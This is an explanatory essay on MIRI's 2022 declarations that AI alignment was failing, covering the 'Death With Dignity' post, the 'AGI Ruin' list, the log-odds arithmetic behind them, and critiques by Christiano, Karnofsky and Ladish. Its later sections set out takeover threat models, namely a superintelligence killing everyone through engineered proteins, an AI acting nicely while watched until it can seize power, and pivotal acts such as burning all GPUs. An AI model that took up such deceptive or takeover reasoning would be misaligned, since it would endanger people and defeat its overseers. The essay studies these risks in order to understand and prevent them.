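# MIRI's 2022 declarations that alignment efforts were failing

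## What MIRI said in 2022 and whose view it was

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that works on the danger of AI systems smarter than people. In 2022 its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in a series of public posts that humanity was very unlikely to learn how to make such systems safe before somebody built one, and that everyone would then die. The two main posts are both by Yudkowsky: "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", published around 1 April, and "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which has 43 numbered items and was published on 5 June.

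Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in every important domain. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) count economic, scientific and military ability among those domains in *The Problem*, MIRI's later introduction to the subject, and they expect AGI to lead to superintelligence quickly.

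Alignment is a problem because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing in their goals directly. A developer starts with a neural network, which is a huge collection of adjustable numbers. The developer runs it on examples, scores the output, adjusts the numbers to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The developer can see the network's behaviour and score, but can't tell for certain from these what the finished network is aiming at. A network that aims at something other than what the developer intended may score just as well.

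According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that the assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities interested in existential risk and good reasoning. In 2013 it took up "agent foundations", which is mathematical theory about what reasoning and deciding are, and in 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy research programme. By 2022 MIRI had worked on alignment for nearly two decades, so a verdict of failure from its leaders carried some weight. It was a small organisation, spending a little over $7.4 million in 2020.

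### From the 2020 update to July 2022

MIRI's pessimism built up in public over more than a year. In *2020 updates and strategy*, dated 21 December 2020, Soares announced that he and Yudkowsky had lost too much hope in the 2017 programme to keep their main efforts there. MIRI's research leadership also remained "quite pessimistic" about most alignment proposals it had seen. The organisation was looking for a new plan and held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because it wanted firmer plans before making its case to donors.

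In early September 2021 Yudkowsky took questions from a group of anonymous invitees in an online chat, and MIRI published the transcript that November. One of them asked how he would reassign the researchers in the chat. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know, that the situation looked "incredibly grim", and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could instead prepare for a "miracle", by which he meant a surprise showing that he was wrong about the problem in a way that helped.

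Another participant asked whether the main problem was technical or social. Yudkowsky said it was technical, because even a few cooperating projects could not align an AI powerful enough to stop the next group from building an unaligned one a few months or two years later. The participant objected that this sounded like a coordination failure, since humanity could simply decline to build such an AI. Yudkowsky answered that no remotely plausible degree of coordination would achieve that, which left a technical problem. His conclusion depends heavily on a judgment about politics that MIRI's leaders later revised enough to put policy work first.

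MIRI also published transcripts of its arguments with people who disagreed. The first is a debate between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo, with Soares moderating. Later ones included Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Carl Shulman, Holden Karnofsky and others. The last, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), features the alignment researcher Rohin Shah and is dated 2 March, a month before the April post.

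The April post was blunter than the statements before it. Yudkowsky opened by saying it was obvious that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard. He wrote that MIRI had not solved the problem but at least knew it had not, and that Christiano's "incredibly complicated schemes" had no chance of working before DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, destroyed the world. He expected Chris Olah's research on reading the insides of neural networks to produce, at best, a speculative warning that managers would find reasons to overrule. Because he thought survival looked out of reach, Yudkowsky proposed that people aim to help humanity "die with dignity". He defined dignity by the log odds of survival, so any improvement in the odds counted.

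He gave the reasons in June, in a three-part list that he called poorly organised. In the first part, he argues that the problem is lethal and that people must solve it at a dangerous level of capability. In the second and longest, he argues that current methods will not solve it. The third and harshest is about the state of the research field.

On July 12, Soares reviewed about a dozen research plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) and concluded that most of the field was not working on the difficulty he expected to be fatal. On July 27, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he put the chance of AI ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

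### What would have counted as success

At the start of the June list, Yudkowsky set a low standard for solving alignment. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some "pivotal" engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than one billion people. A pivotal task, or pivotal act, is a single large action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He wrote that alignment would count as solved if anybody at all survived. He was not asking for mathematical proof of safety, an AI that shares human values exactly, or certainty.

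He claimed that humanity was not on course to meet even this low bar, which is a stronger claim, and easier to disprove, than saying it would miss a higher one. He also thought that nearly all the difficulty lay in getting from near-certain death to anything less, and that a developer who had come that far could probably push the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. The one demanding part of the bar is the word "powerful". A harmless chatbot does not meet it, because it cannot stop the next developer. Soares adopted the same under-fifty-percent standard in *A central AI alignment problem*, the post that preceded his July review, and called the pursuit of provable guarantees silly.

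Neither man said that alignment was impossible. Yudkowsky wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turn out to work.

Yudkowsky illustrates such an idea with the history of neural networks. Each unit in a network passes its input through a small function. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Training sends a correction signal backwards through the layers and multiplies it at each layer by the slope of that function, which for the standard sigmoid never exceeds one quarter. If we ignore the network's other numbers, ten layers shrink the signal at least a millionfold, so the early layers barely learn. The replacement, ReLU, is max(*x*, 0), which returns the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is one for any positive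 input, so the signal gets through. The fix is trivial to write down, but the field took decades to find and adopt it. Yudkowsky complained that alignment researchers would still be working with the equivalent of sigmoids when a mistake would be fatal. He thought a century with unlimited retries would have been enough, but he expected people to have neither the time nor the retries.

Soares gave a different account of why the outlook was bad. He called it "flatly false" that he considered alignment extraordinarily difficult on a technical level, and listed this idea among his least favourite misconceptions about his views. He saw alignment as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, perhaps somewhat harder than usual. He granted that people would probably have to master general intelligence before they had spent much time working with it, but wrote that this alone did not undermine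 his hope. He was less hopeful because almost nobody was working on the central difficulties. In his July review, he used the phrase "death by problem not assailed".

Yudkowsky emphasised a different cause. In item 3 of the June list, he wrote that practically all of the real lethality comes from having to succeed on the first try. He and Soares agreed closely on the forecast but less closely on its cause, so different developments ought to change their minds. Soares wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent plans aimed at the core problem, he would start to think the odds favourable, even while doubting each plan. A comparable sentence is hard to find in the June list, where Yudkowsky predicted that another billion dollars for the field would produce mostly noise.

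### How serious the April post was

The date caused confusion, and Yudkowsky added to it. In Q6, the last of the post's questions and answers, an imagined reader asks whether all of this is just an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!" and adds that it might also be a preview of what people would need to say later.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote in a comment under the post that only the title and the answer to Q6 were jokes. Yudkowsky and Soares read and endorsed the comment. Bensinger explained that the title was a joke because neither a belief that the odds are bad nor a way of staying motivated is a strategy. The answer to Q6 was a joke because Yudkowsky half-pretended there that the rest of the post was one. Bensinger said everything else was Yudkowsky's honest view, allowing for some loose talk such as "0%". The September 2021 chat supports this reading,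 because Yudkowsky had already spoken there of trying to "die with more dignity", seven months before the April Fool's Day post.

Bensinger then took several things that "MIRI's new strategy" might mean and marked each one true or false.

| Possible meaning | Bensinger's answer |
|---|---|
| A plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by their say in decisions, thinks humanity's chance of success is very low, and will decide accordingly | True, and not wildly different from much of MIRI's past |
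| Everyone on the research team thinks the chance of success is extremely low, say below 5% | False |
| MIRI will require its researchers to think in terms of "death with dignity" | False |
| MIRI has given up on reducing the risk from AI | False |
| MIRI is making pessimism part of its identity and will refuse to update if things improve | False |

In the one reading that is true, people are weighted by their say in decisions, so a few senior people can make up the plurality. Bensinger wrote elsewhere that the relevant leadership included more people than Yudkowsky and Soares but gave a lot of weight to what those two thought.

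Bensinger had some numbers to support the second reading. In May 2021 he had surveyed people working on long-term AI risk. His *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) records that one question asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Five respondents who named MIRI as their employer answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. These are not probabilities of extinction. Extinction would qualify, but as one respondent pointed out, so might a future far better than the present that still fell well short of what was possible.

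The survey question also covers outcomes other than extinction caused by misaligned AI, so a person who answered 70% cannot have put the probability of that kind of extinction above 70%. Three of the five respondents were therefore well short of near-certainty, which is enough for Bensinger's purpose of rebutting a claim about "everyone". But five answers are not enough to show what MIRI's researchers thought on average. Seventeen people at MIRI received the survey, and the other twelve either did not reply or did not name their employer. Bensinger warned that the five might be much more pessimistic or optimistic than the rest. The answers were also nearly a year old by April 2022, though he doubted that the range of views had changed much.

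The claim that MIRI had given up is mostly false, but not entirely. In the post, Yudkowsky called it ridiculous to read dignity as accepting death without a fight. But he also wrote that he had somewhat burned himself out when the chance of survival had looked closer to 50%, and that he was now partly taking time off and trying a little less hard. By that summer, according to Bensinger, neither Yudkowsky nor Soares was focusing on his own alignment research, because neither knew of a promising enough direction. Others at MIRI continued their alignment research.

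Soares's view had changed less. In 2014 the *Financial Times* reported that he gave a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose into double digits for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, then fell back. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky spoke out when he did because both men had drifted from quite gloomy to gloomier, had become less sure what would help, and so had put more hope in candid conversation among a larger group of people.

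In April 2022 the verdict was that of Yudkowsky and Soares. Senior colleagues agreed with it enough for it to steer the organisation, but at least some of MIRI's researchers were noticeably less pessimistic. The verdict later became more official. The 2024 update, written by MIRI's new chief executive, calls it "very unlikely" that the alignment field will make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and uses "we" throughout. Soares, now MIRI's president, was still warning in October 2026 that AI could cause extinction within a decade, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out* (2026). By then he had paid nothing into his retirement account for ten years, having stopped well before the 2022 posts.

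### The claims behind the verdict

Soares argued in his 27 July post that a forecast of survival is more fragile than a forecast of failure, because survival needs many things to go right. The leading developers need time and a workable way to use their AI, researchers need to solve the technical problem, and the organisation that gets there first needs to be able to tell a real solution from a fake one. As an example with made-up numbers, if survival takes three such things and each has an even chance, the chance of getting all three is 12.5% if they are independent and 50% if they are perfectly correlated.

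Soares accepted that the factors are correlated, so the true figure is higher than simply multiplying their probabilities would give. But he attributed the correlation to humanity's general competence, which he rated low after watching governments handle COVID-19. This answers the charge of careless multiplication, but it also means that a good part of his 90% comes from a judgment about institutions, which no result in machine learning would settle.

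A commenter found another gap. Soares's model took it for granted that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without listing this as an assumption. Yudkowsky had argued for it in the first two items of the June list. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, passed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself, and he saw no reason for AI to stop at the human level in other fields. A system that capable, he thought, could use an internet connection to get people to build whatever it needed. The assumption belongs in any fair statement of the verdict, which comes down to six claims:

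1. A misaligned AI above some level of capability would kill everyone, so people get only one attempt at aligning the first AI that reaches it.
2. The leading developer has perhaps two years to get this right, because others will soon be able to build the same thing and some of them will be careless.
3. Training an AI in safe conditions does not give it goals that hold up in dangerous ones, although its abilities do carry over.
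4. Interpretability, the attempt to read what a network is computing from its internal numbers, is too weak to show whether an AI is plotting against its operators, and a warning would not tell anyone how to build a safe one.
5. Research on the core of the problem has stalled, at MIRI and elsewhere, while most of the field works on other things.
6. AGI may be only years away, which is too soon for research moving at that pace.

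## "Dying with dignity": measuring progress in log odds

The April post combines a forecast with advice on how to live with it. The forecast rests on the six claims above. Some people who reject the forecast still accept the advice, because it includes a way to measure progress on alignment that doesn't require agreement on how bad things are.

Yudkowsky started from a problem of motivation. Someone who puts humanity's chance of survival at 0.1% could do superb work and double it, but only to 0.2%, and it's hard to keep going for so small a gain. He suggested that people tie their feelings to dignity, which was within reach, instead of to survival, which they probably wouldn't get. He accepted that enough dignity from enough people would add up to survival, but he told readers not to get their hopes up because he expected more bad news.

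Yudkowsky used "dignity" in two senses. By his formal definition, dignity is whatever raises the log odds of humanity's survival. But he also wrote about what would look better on humanity's tombstone, and by that standard it is more dignified if the leading AI companies understand the danger and back off, even if a less careful competitor destroys the world a year later. By the formal definition, backing off would be dignified only to the extent that it had a chance of helping.

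### The arithmetic

If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 0.1% chance is odds of 1 to 999. The log odds, in bits, are log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Adding one bit doubles the odds, which moves the probability from *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
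| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

For small steps, the gain in probability per bit is *p*(1 − *p*)·ln 2, which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0% or 100%. This formula only roughly approximates the gain from a whole bit. At 50% it gives 17.3 percentage points, close to the true 16.7, but at 0.1% it gives 0.07 points when the true gain is 0.1, because the curve gets steeper during the step.

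A graph of probability against bits is an S-shaped logistic curve. Yudkowsky thought humanity was near the bottom of this curve, where a lot of progress barely raises the probability. It takes about ten bits to get from 0.1% to 50%. The first bit adds a tenth of a percentage point and the last adds about seventeen points.

Yudkowsky wrote that a project that doubles humanity's chance "from 0% to 0%" earns one bit. Doubling the probability adds about one bit only when the chance is small. Going from 40% to 80% also doubles the probability, but it multiplies the odds by six, which is about 2.6 bits.

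The curve comes from MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by Yudkowsky. One character, Amber, has invested in a company building trading drones with no serious plan for security. She asks a security expert, Coral, to help raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1, some tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, and the chance would still round to 0.0%. The same fivefold improvement would raise a 15% chance to about 47%.

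Coral concludes that people should give up on what they can't save, and that Amber might do better to find a different drone project with somebody else in charge. In 2022 Yudkowsky applied the same curve to the whole planet, where nobody has another project to switch to. So he concluded instead that people should keep working and measure progress in a unit that doesn't round small gains to zero.

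### Measuring work without agreeing on the odds

Paul Christiano, whose research Yudkowsky had dismissed near the start of the post, disagreed with most of its factual claims and disliked most of its wording. But he liked measuring progress in log odds, because he thought people with very different views could agree more easily on how many bits a piece of research was worth than on how much it reduced the risk.

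In his example, Christiano put his own estimate of the risk of doom at 20% and Yudkowsky's at 99%. He imagined that after a smashing success on a problem both men thought incredibly important, his estimate might fall to 10% and Yudkowsky's to 98%. Christiano's change is ten times as large in percentage points, but the two changes are nearly equal in bits, because the odds of survival improve by 1.2 bits in his estimate and 1.0 in Yudkowsky's.

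Another commenter compared this to picking a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. Two people can agree on that even if one thinks the lock has three dials, which would leave 6.6 bits to find, and the other thinks it has ten, which would leave 29.9.

A third commenter described a model in which the idea works exactly. In it, alignment succeeds if the quality of the research passes some threshold *T*, and that quality is *m* plus a random error drawn from a logistic distribution with spread *s*. The log odds of success, using natural logarithms, are then (*m* − *T*)/*s*. Work that raises *m* by one unit adds 1/*s* to the log odds whatever *T* is, so people who disagree only about *T* will give that work the same score.

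In practice they disagreed about more than the threshold. Soares thought most research plans missed the central difficulty altogether, and a plan like that adds almost nothing to *m*. An optimist might credit the same plan with a full bit. So log odds separate how much some work helps from how doomed everyone is anyway, but they don't settle how much the work helps, which was a large part of the argument between MIRI's leaders and the rest of the field.

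### What the frame is meant to prevent

Much of the April post is about mistakes people make when frightened. Yudkowsky imagines a reader who has a clever scheme for saving the world, though there are good arguments that it won't work. The reader reasons that if those arguments are right, everyone is dead anyway, so it makes sense to act as if they are wrong. Yudkowsky answers that this person has stopped living in the real world and moved to one that is easier to save.

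He also thought that people who reason this way don't stop at one assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they say that they are doomed if it's true, so they may as well assume it isn't. If each assumption has a one-in-five chance of being right and they are independent, someone who makes three is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%. Yudkowsky wrote that if there were a good argument for betting everything on an improbable assumption, a person could make exactly one such assumption in a lifetime, but people who reason this way usually don't count how many they have made.

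He expected the schemes to be worse than they look, and compared alignment to rocket prototyping and computer security, where things go wrong in unforeseen ways. He guessed that a plan that seemed certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance in reality, and that one that seemed to have a 40% chance would have no chance. These numbers are a rule of thumb with no data behind them. He added that such schemes are often harmful, because they take resources from people working on the problem as it really is.

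The imagined reader then asks why they shouldn't tell people that things are fine, to avoid panic and despair and to collect more money and support. Yudkowsky answers that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can't coordinate with others or among themselves. If an unexpected chance of survival turned up, they would need others to believe them quickly, after lying to them for years. He also doesn't want anyone screaming in the streets, because that makes people associate the belief with those who can't control their emotions.

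His argument about ethics was similar. Somebody who judges actions by their consequences might conclude that they should rob a bank and give the money to the poor. Yudkowsky thought some people automatically see the other consequences, such as the damage to everyone's ability to store money safely, while others see only the benefit to the poor. He told the second group to stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong. He described himself as fairly safe to be around as the world ended, because he would do something extreme and unethical only if it would really save the world, and he thought no such action existed.

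That safety depends on the forecast that the scheme will fail, and one commenter challenged it on those grounds, arguing that people should break moral rules for even a one-in-100,000 improvement. Others replied that people can't judge gains that small and often do harm when they mean to help. The commenter also listed ways to buy time, including an indefinite halt to chip production, and suggested boosting research output with drugs and electrodes wired to scientists' pleasure centres. Yudkowsky asked how likely the world was to survive if it gained three or six years. When the commenter admitted that the odds were low, he replied that the plan was apparently to do the bad thing and then almost certainly die anyway.

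### Most of the benefit comes from the hopeful case

The arithmetic also provides an argument against Yudkowsky's advice. Suppose a researcher mostly shares his view but isn't sure of it. She assigns 90% probability to a grim world, where the chance of survival is 0.1%, and 10% to a hopeful world, where it is 50%. Suppose also that some piece of work adds one bit to the log odds of survival in whichever world is real.

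In the hopeful world, which she weights at 10%, it adds 16.7 percentage points, so it contributes 1.67 points. In the grim world, which she weights at 90%, it adds 0.1 points, so it contributes 0.09. About 95% of the benefit therefore comes from the hopeful world, which she thinks is probably not real. Even if she weighted the hopeful world at 0.6%, it would supply half of the benefit.

This matters only when she has to choose between work that helps more in one world and work that helps more in the other. A project that adds one bit in the hopeful world and nothing in the grim one is worth as much to her as a project that adds 4.3 bits in the grim world and nothing in the hopeful one. If she scored the two by average bits, weighting each world by how likely she thinks it is, she would rate the second project almost forty times higher. One commenter pointed out at the time that it makes sense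 to favour actions that help if your model is wrong and you are nearer the middle of the curve, and that this is hard to see when progress is measured in log odds.

This looks a lot like the expected utility argument that the imagined reader makes and Yudkowsky rejects. His main answer was that in the worlds where people survive, they do so because they faced their situation as it was and were ready to use whatever miracle came along. He thought it much less likely that the particular miracle somebody had bet on would happen. The rest of his reply was about how people behave, such as their habit of stacking assumptions.

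Most of this is good advice, but it doesn't really answer the researcher above. She has a 10% doubt about her whole outlook, which puts her overall estimate of survival at about 5%, and she is giving that doubt its proper weight, not assuming that a favourite scheme will work. Yudkowsky could still say that 10% is far too high. He wrote that being wrong about something very difficult usually makes it harder, just as a rocket built on mistaken ideas tends to explode early and doesn't fly better than planned. Somebody who agrees with him and gives the hopeful world far less than 0.6% can ignore it. Anybody less certain would misdirect their effort by counting bits only in the grim world.

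Yudkowsky used probability when deciding how hard to work. He had eased off since survival seemed closer to 50%, reasoning that efforts matter more where the curve is steeper. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) similarly suggests working more and playing less in the middle of the S-curve, and not sacrificing so much of the present at the bottom. On a strict reading of the log-odds rule, however, a bit earns the same dignity anywhere on the curve, so there would be no reason to ease off.

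One commenter made the more technical objection that maximising average log odds can lower the chance of survival. The commenter compared a flat 0.5% chance with a coin flip between 0.1% and 1%. The coin flip gives a 0.55% chance overall, but the average of its two log odds corresponds to only about 0.32%, so someone maximising average log odds would choose the flat 0.5%. Such a person might also avoid learning useful facts, because learning them would spread out the possible odds.

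Yudkowsky replied by comparing log odds to a gambler's money. A gambler who expects to make many more bets shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of bankruptcy, even though the bet is profitable on average. It is better to bet a fraction each time. Similarly, he wrote, people should care about the plain probability of survival in the long run and collect log odds in the short run, at least until that probability is no longer very low. This mostly answers the objection, but it makes log odds a rule of thumb for choosing the next step. The commenter also noted that anyone who expects to keep gaining log odds should raise their estimate of survival now.

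### Whether it discourages people

The top comment under the post, by a user called AI_WAIFU, objected that aiming to help humanity die with dignity amounts emotionally to giving up, whatever the best plan turns out to be. AI_WAIFU, who didn't dispute the odds, argued that people fight harder for a future they want and expected the post's attitude to push them towards "ineffective doomerism".

Commenters reacted differently to the post. One wrote that it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because they could no longer leave it to the experts. Another wrote that they were going drinking. These few comments describe people's feelings, so they don't show whether the post led to more or less alignment research.

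Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), proposed a different name for the same strategy. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a card that could still win the game for a losing player. A good player who is far behind works out which unlikely draws would be enough and plays to be ready for one of them. Ladish found this framing more motivating. He pointed out that a web search for "dying with dignity" mostly brings up terminally ill patients ending their own lives, which suggests accepting death. He also mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail.

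Commenters on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* pointed out a weakness in its card-game analogy. A Magic player knows what is in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive AI. Someone who plays to the outs they can think of may ruin others they never noticed. One commenter imagined a hundred people doing this without shared leadership, often working against each other. Another worried about a small minority of readers, because a plan that does huge damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem.

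Ladish agreed that people shouldn't bet on comfortable improbabilities, and said that anybody without a real out should look for one. But he thought it was fine to work on one of several things that all have to go right, even if the others probably won't. A researcher who does this makes the mistake Yudkowsky described only if they believe that somebody else will supply the rest and plan accordingly.

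The best defence of the word "dignity" came from a commenter under Ladish's post. The commenter argued that when every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at 0%, people can't rank plans by their effect on it, but they may still be able to tell which is more dignified, because they have a finer sense for that. This would make the word's double meaning useful, though the commenter admitted that the case for the frame depends on people having this finer sense. That's plausible for honesty and avoiding recklessness, where most people have decent instincts, but less so for choosing between two research programmes.

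*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, which mostly follows the AI researcher Connor Leahy's reading of the post, offers a different defence. It argues that people who talk themselves into false hope make poor predictions about AI and silly decisions. In this view, aiming for dignity instead of survival distorts their decisions less, because they don't have to change their beliefs.

Rob Bensinger thought both sides had a point. He saw Yudkowsky as guarding against losing sight of reality and AI_WAIFU as guarding against losing motivation, and he thought people differ in which of these they are prone to. He advised people to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked, and he wouldn't have recommended the dignity frame to everyone doing good work on the long-term future. That seems right, and it makes the frame much more a matter of personal taste than the forecast is.

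### Karnofsky's "Success without dignity"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, disputed the forecast itself. In "Success without dignity" (2023) he imagined a future with almost no dignity, in which the groups worried about misaligned AI don't grow or gain influence and their research produces no big surprises. He still gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover. At 10%, one more bit adds about eight percentage points, roughly eighty times what it adds at 0.1%, so people have less need to measure progress in log odds to stay motivated.

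In Karnofsky's story, the first AIs at roughly human level are fairly easy to align. He thought this was plausible, but also that alignment might be extremely hard. AIs learned mostly by predicting huge amounts of human writing, with a small amount of training by reward. This might give them a good understanding of what a supervisor wants and few chances to score better by deceiving the supervisor. Developers could add precautions that take little effort, such as training some AIs to point out dangers in others. He guessed that training would become less favourable to alignment as developers rewarded AIs more for the results of long tasks, and training has since moved in that direction.

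Safe AIs might then come to outnumber dangerous ones. They could do alignment research, find security holes, or help demonstrate the danger clearly enough to make governments act. Karnofsky admitted that his picture was vague and easy to criticize, but he didn't think its flaws were fatal. He thought most successful human efforts, including the eradication of smallpox, look like "dumpster fires" from close up.

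His view also leads to different priorities. If only a miracle can save humanity, almost nothing matters except buying time and supporting brilliant people with unexpected ideas. But duller work on security, safety standards and a good reputation with regulators also helps if ordinary luck might be enough. Karnofsky suspected that the miracle view appeals to people who would rather do revolutionary intellectual work.

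He listed three main reasons his picture might be hopeless. AIs might rapidly surpass human level before anyone has safe ones to help, they might need dangerous ambitions of their own to reach human level, or a few misaligned AIs might be able to cause a catastrophe even if greatly outnumbered by aligned ones. He thought each reason was less than 50% likely to be right. Yudkowsky was far more confident of the first, and expected people to get only one attempt.

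## The first dangerous attempt, the time limit and MIRI's turn to seeking a halt

The first nine items of Yudkowsky's June list form a single argument that somebody has to align an extremely powerful AI on the first try and within a few years. In 2022 he treated this as a technical task, because he thought the world could not simply agree not to build such an AI. MIRI now spends much of its effort trying to bring about such an agreement.

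### Items 1 to 9 as one argument

Yudkowsky assumed his readers already knew two ideas. Orthogonality is the idea that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. Bensinger and colleagues explain to readers new to the subject that, as a result, a superintelligence might kill people to stop them building a rival AI, or its factories might make the planet too hot to live on.

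They also answer the objection from economics that even a party who is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker one. They reply that this holds only while trade is more profitable than taking over. For example, people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and turned many of the surplus horses into glue.

The first two items claim that AI won't stop at human ability and give an example of how a superintelligence could defeat humanity. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds artificial bacteria that spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. Critics have often attacked the nanotechnology, but Yudkowsky offered the scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so the argument still holds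 if that route fails and another works.

Bensinger and colleagues use a less exotic lower bound, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people. Such a nation would do almost two hundred years of thinking every week. They accept that experiments would slow it down, but point out that space probe designers manage with few tests by planning carefully. That seems a good answer for engineering based on well-understood physics, but it's weaker for biology, where simulations are still a poor substitute for many experiments.

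Item 3 introduces the first critical try, which is the first time an AI runs at a level where misalignment would be fatal. Yudkowsky granted that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but they can't learn from a fatal mistake and try again. His examples of AIs at that level include one that could gain internet access without permission and hire somebody to build what it designs, and one that could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. So the critical try could happen during a test, not only at a planned launch.

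The time limit comes in item 4. Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If the leader held back, that would only delay the danger. He thought either constraint alone would be a terrible challenge by historical standards.

The time limit also means that the leader's success isn't enough. Suppose the leader builds a safe AI and five other developers then build their own, each with an independent 90% chance of making it safe. All five would succeed only 59% of the time, and with twenty developers, all would succeed only 12% of the time. Developers who copied the leader's method would tend to succeed together, which would improve the odds, but Yudkowsky expected some developers not to care about safety.

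He therefore rejected the idea of building only weak AIs. A sponge is very safe, he wrote, but building one doesn't stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. He argued that somebody has to use a strong AI for a pivotal act that stops everyone else. His example was "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which developers train AI. He offered it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be, not as a recommendation, and said that all the real candidates were politically unacceptable and would probably stay so.

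In item 7, Yudkowsky argued that no "pivotal weak act" exists, meaning that no AI weak enough to be safe could stop all the other developers. People can't stop them now, because those developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people trying. An AI that could stop them would have to do things people can't, and he thought that would make it dangerous. He also argued that a developer couldn't build an AI that can do only the pivotal act, just as an AI that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. The AI's safety would therefore depend on a design that keeps working while the AI is able to kill everyone, much as a nuclear reactor depends on active control.

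This part of the argument treats capability too much like a single scale. An AI might be far better than people at designing tamper-proof chips or finding security holes and still be unable to defeat people. Yudkowsky could reply that better chips won't stop a careless developer unless governments require everyone to use them. That's true, but then political agreement is what's missing, and a more powerful AI isn't the only conceivable way to get it.

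### Which steps depend on a sudden takeoff

Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In 2018 Christiano proposed calling a takeoff gradual, rather than sudden, if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, a doubling takes about 23 years, and even a gradual takeoff by this definition would make world output grow faster than it ever has.

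There is a first critical try whether takeoff is sudden or gradual, but the speed affects how much the first dangerous AI differs from the last safe one. If AI jumps from harmless to overwhelming in a month, experience with the older system may be nearly useless. If developers have spent three years with systems only slightly weaker, they have much more relevant experience, though they may still miss a problem that appears only at the end.

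Item 4 doesn't require a sudden takeoff. A gradual one might even make the crowding worse, since more developers would be close to the front, though a two-year lead would matter less. That lead could be enough to dominate the world if AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a few months, but if that takes ten years, a developer two years ahead has only a moderately better system than its rivals.

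Of all the parts of the argument, the pivotal act depends most on a sudden takeoff. A single project can stop all the others by force only if it is far ahead of them and of every government. In a gradual takeoff, no project may ever get that far ahead. A rogue AI would have the same difficulty, because many other AIs would be nearly as capable. People benefit from this only if enough of those other AIs are on their side. If developers have all used the same flawed method, there may be many misaligned AIs instead of one.

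### Christiano's objections and MIRI's replies

Christiano published "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" two weeks after the June list, and agreed with a lot of it. He thought that AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that experts might not agree on the danger until it was already serious, and that governments might respond uselessly. He also expected AI to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable in years, or possibly months, rather than decades.

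Christiano accepted that alignment must work on the first critical try, but he accused Yudkowsky of treating this as if it meant that people can't learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano thought they could learn a great deal, because researchers can build small models of alignment failures and set themselves standards, which they can't yet meet, for understanding a network. But in his view nothing forces developers to pass these tests before they build AGI, which makes the institutional problem much harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

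In MIRI's later reply, Bensinger and colleagues argue that you can't learn whether somebody would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you're watching. An AI that can't take over is in the same position, and acting nicely until it gets a chance is an obvious strategy. They think a theory might one day connect an AI's behaviour in training with its behaviour afterwards, but nobody has one. They argue that the only complete test would be to give the AI real power and see what happens.

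This is a strong argument against trusting good behaviour in tests, but a weaker one against experiments in general, because researchers can also study how goals form during training or which methods make deception more common. Christiano and MIRI also disagree about how much the findings would apply to a much smarter AI, which is a separate question about training.

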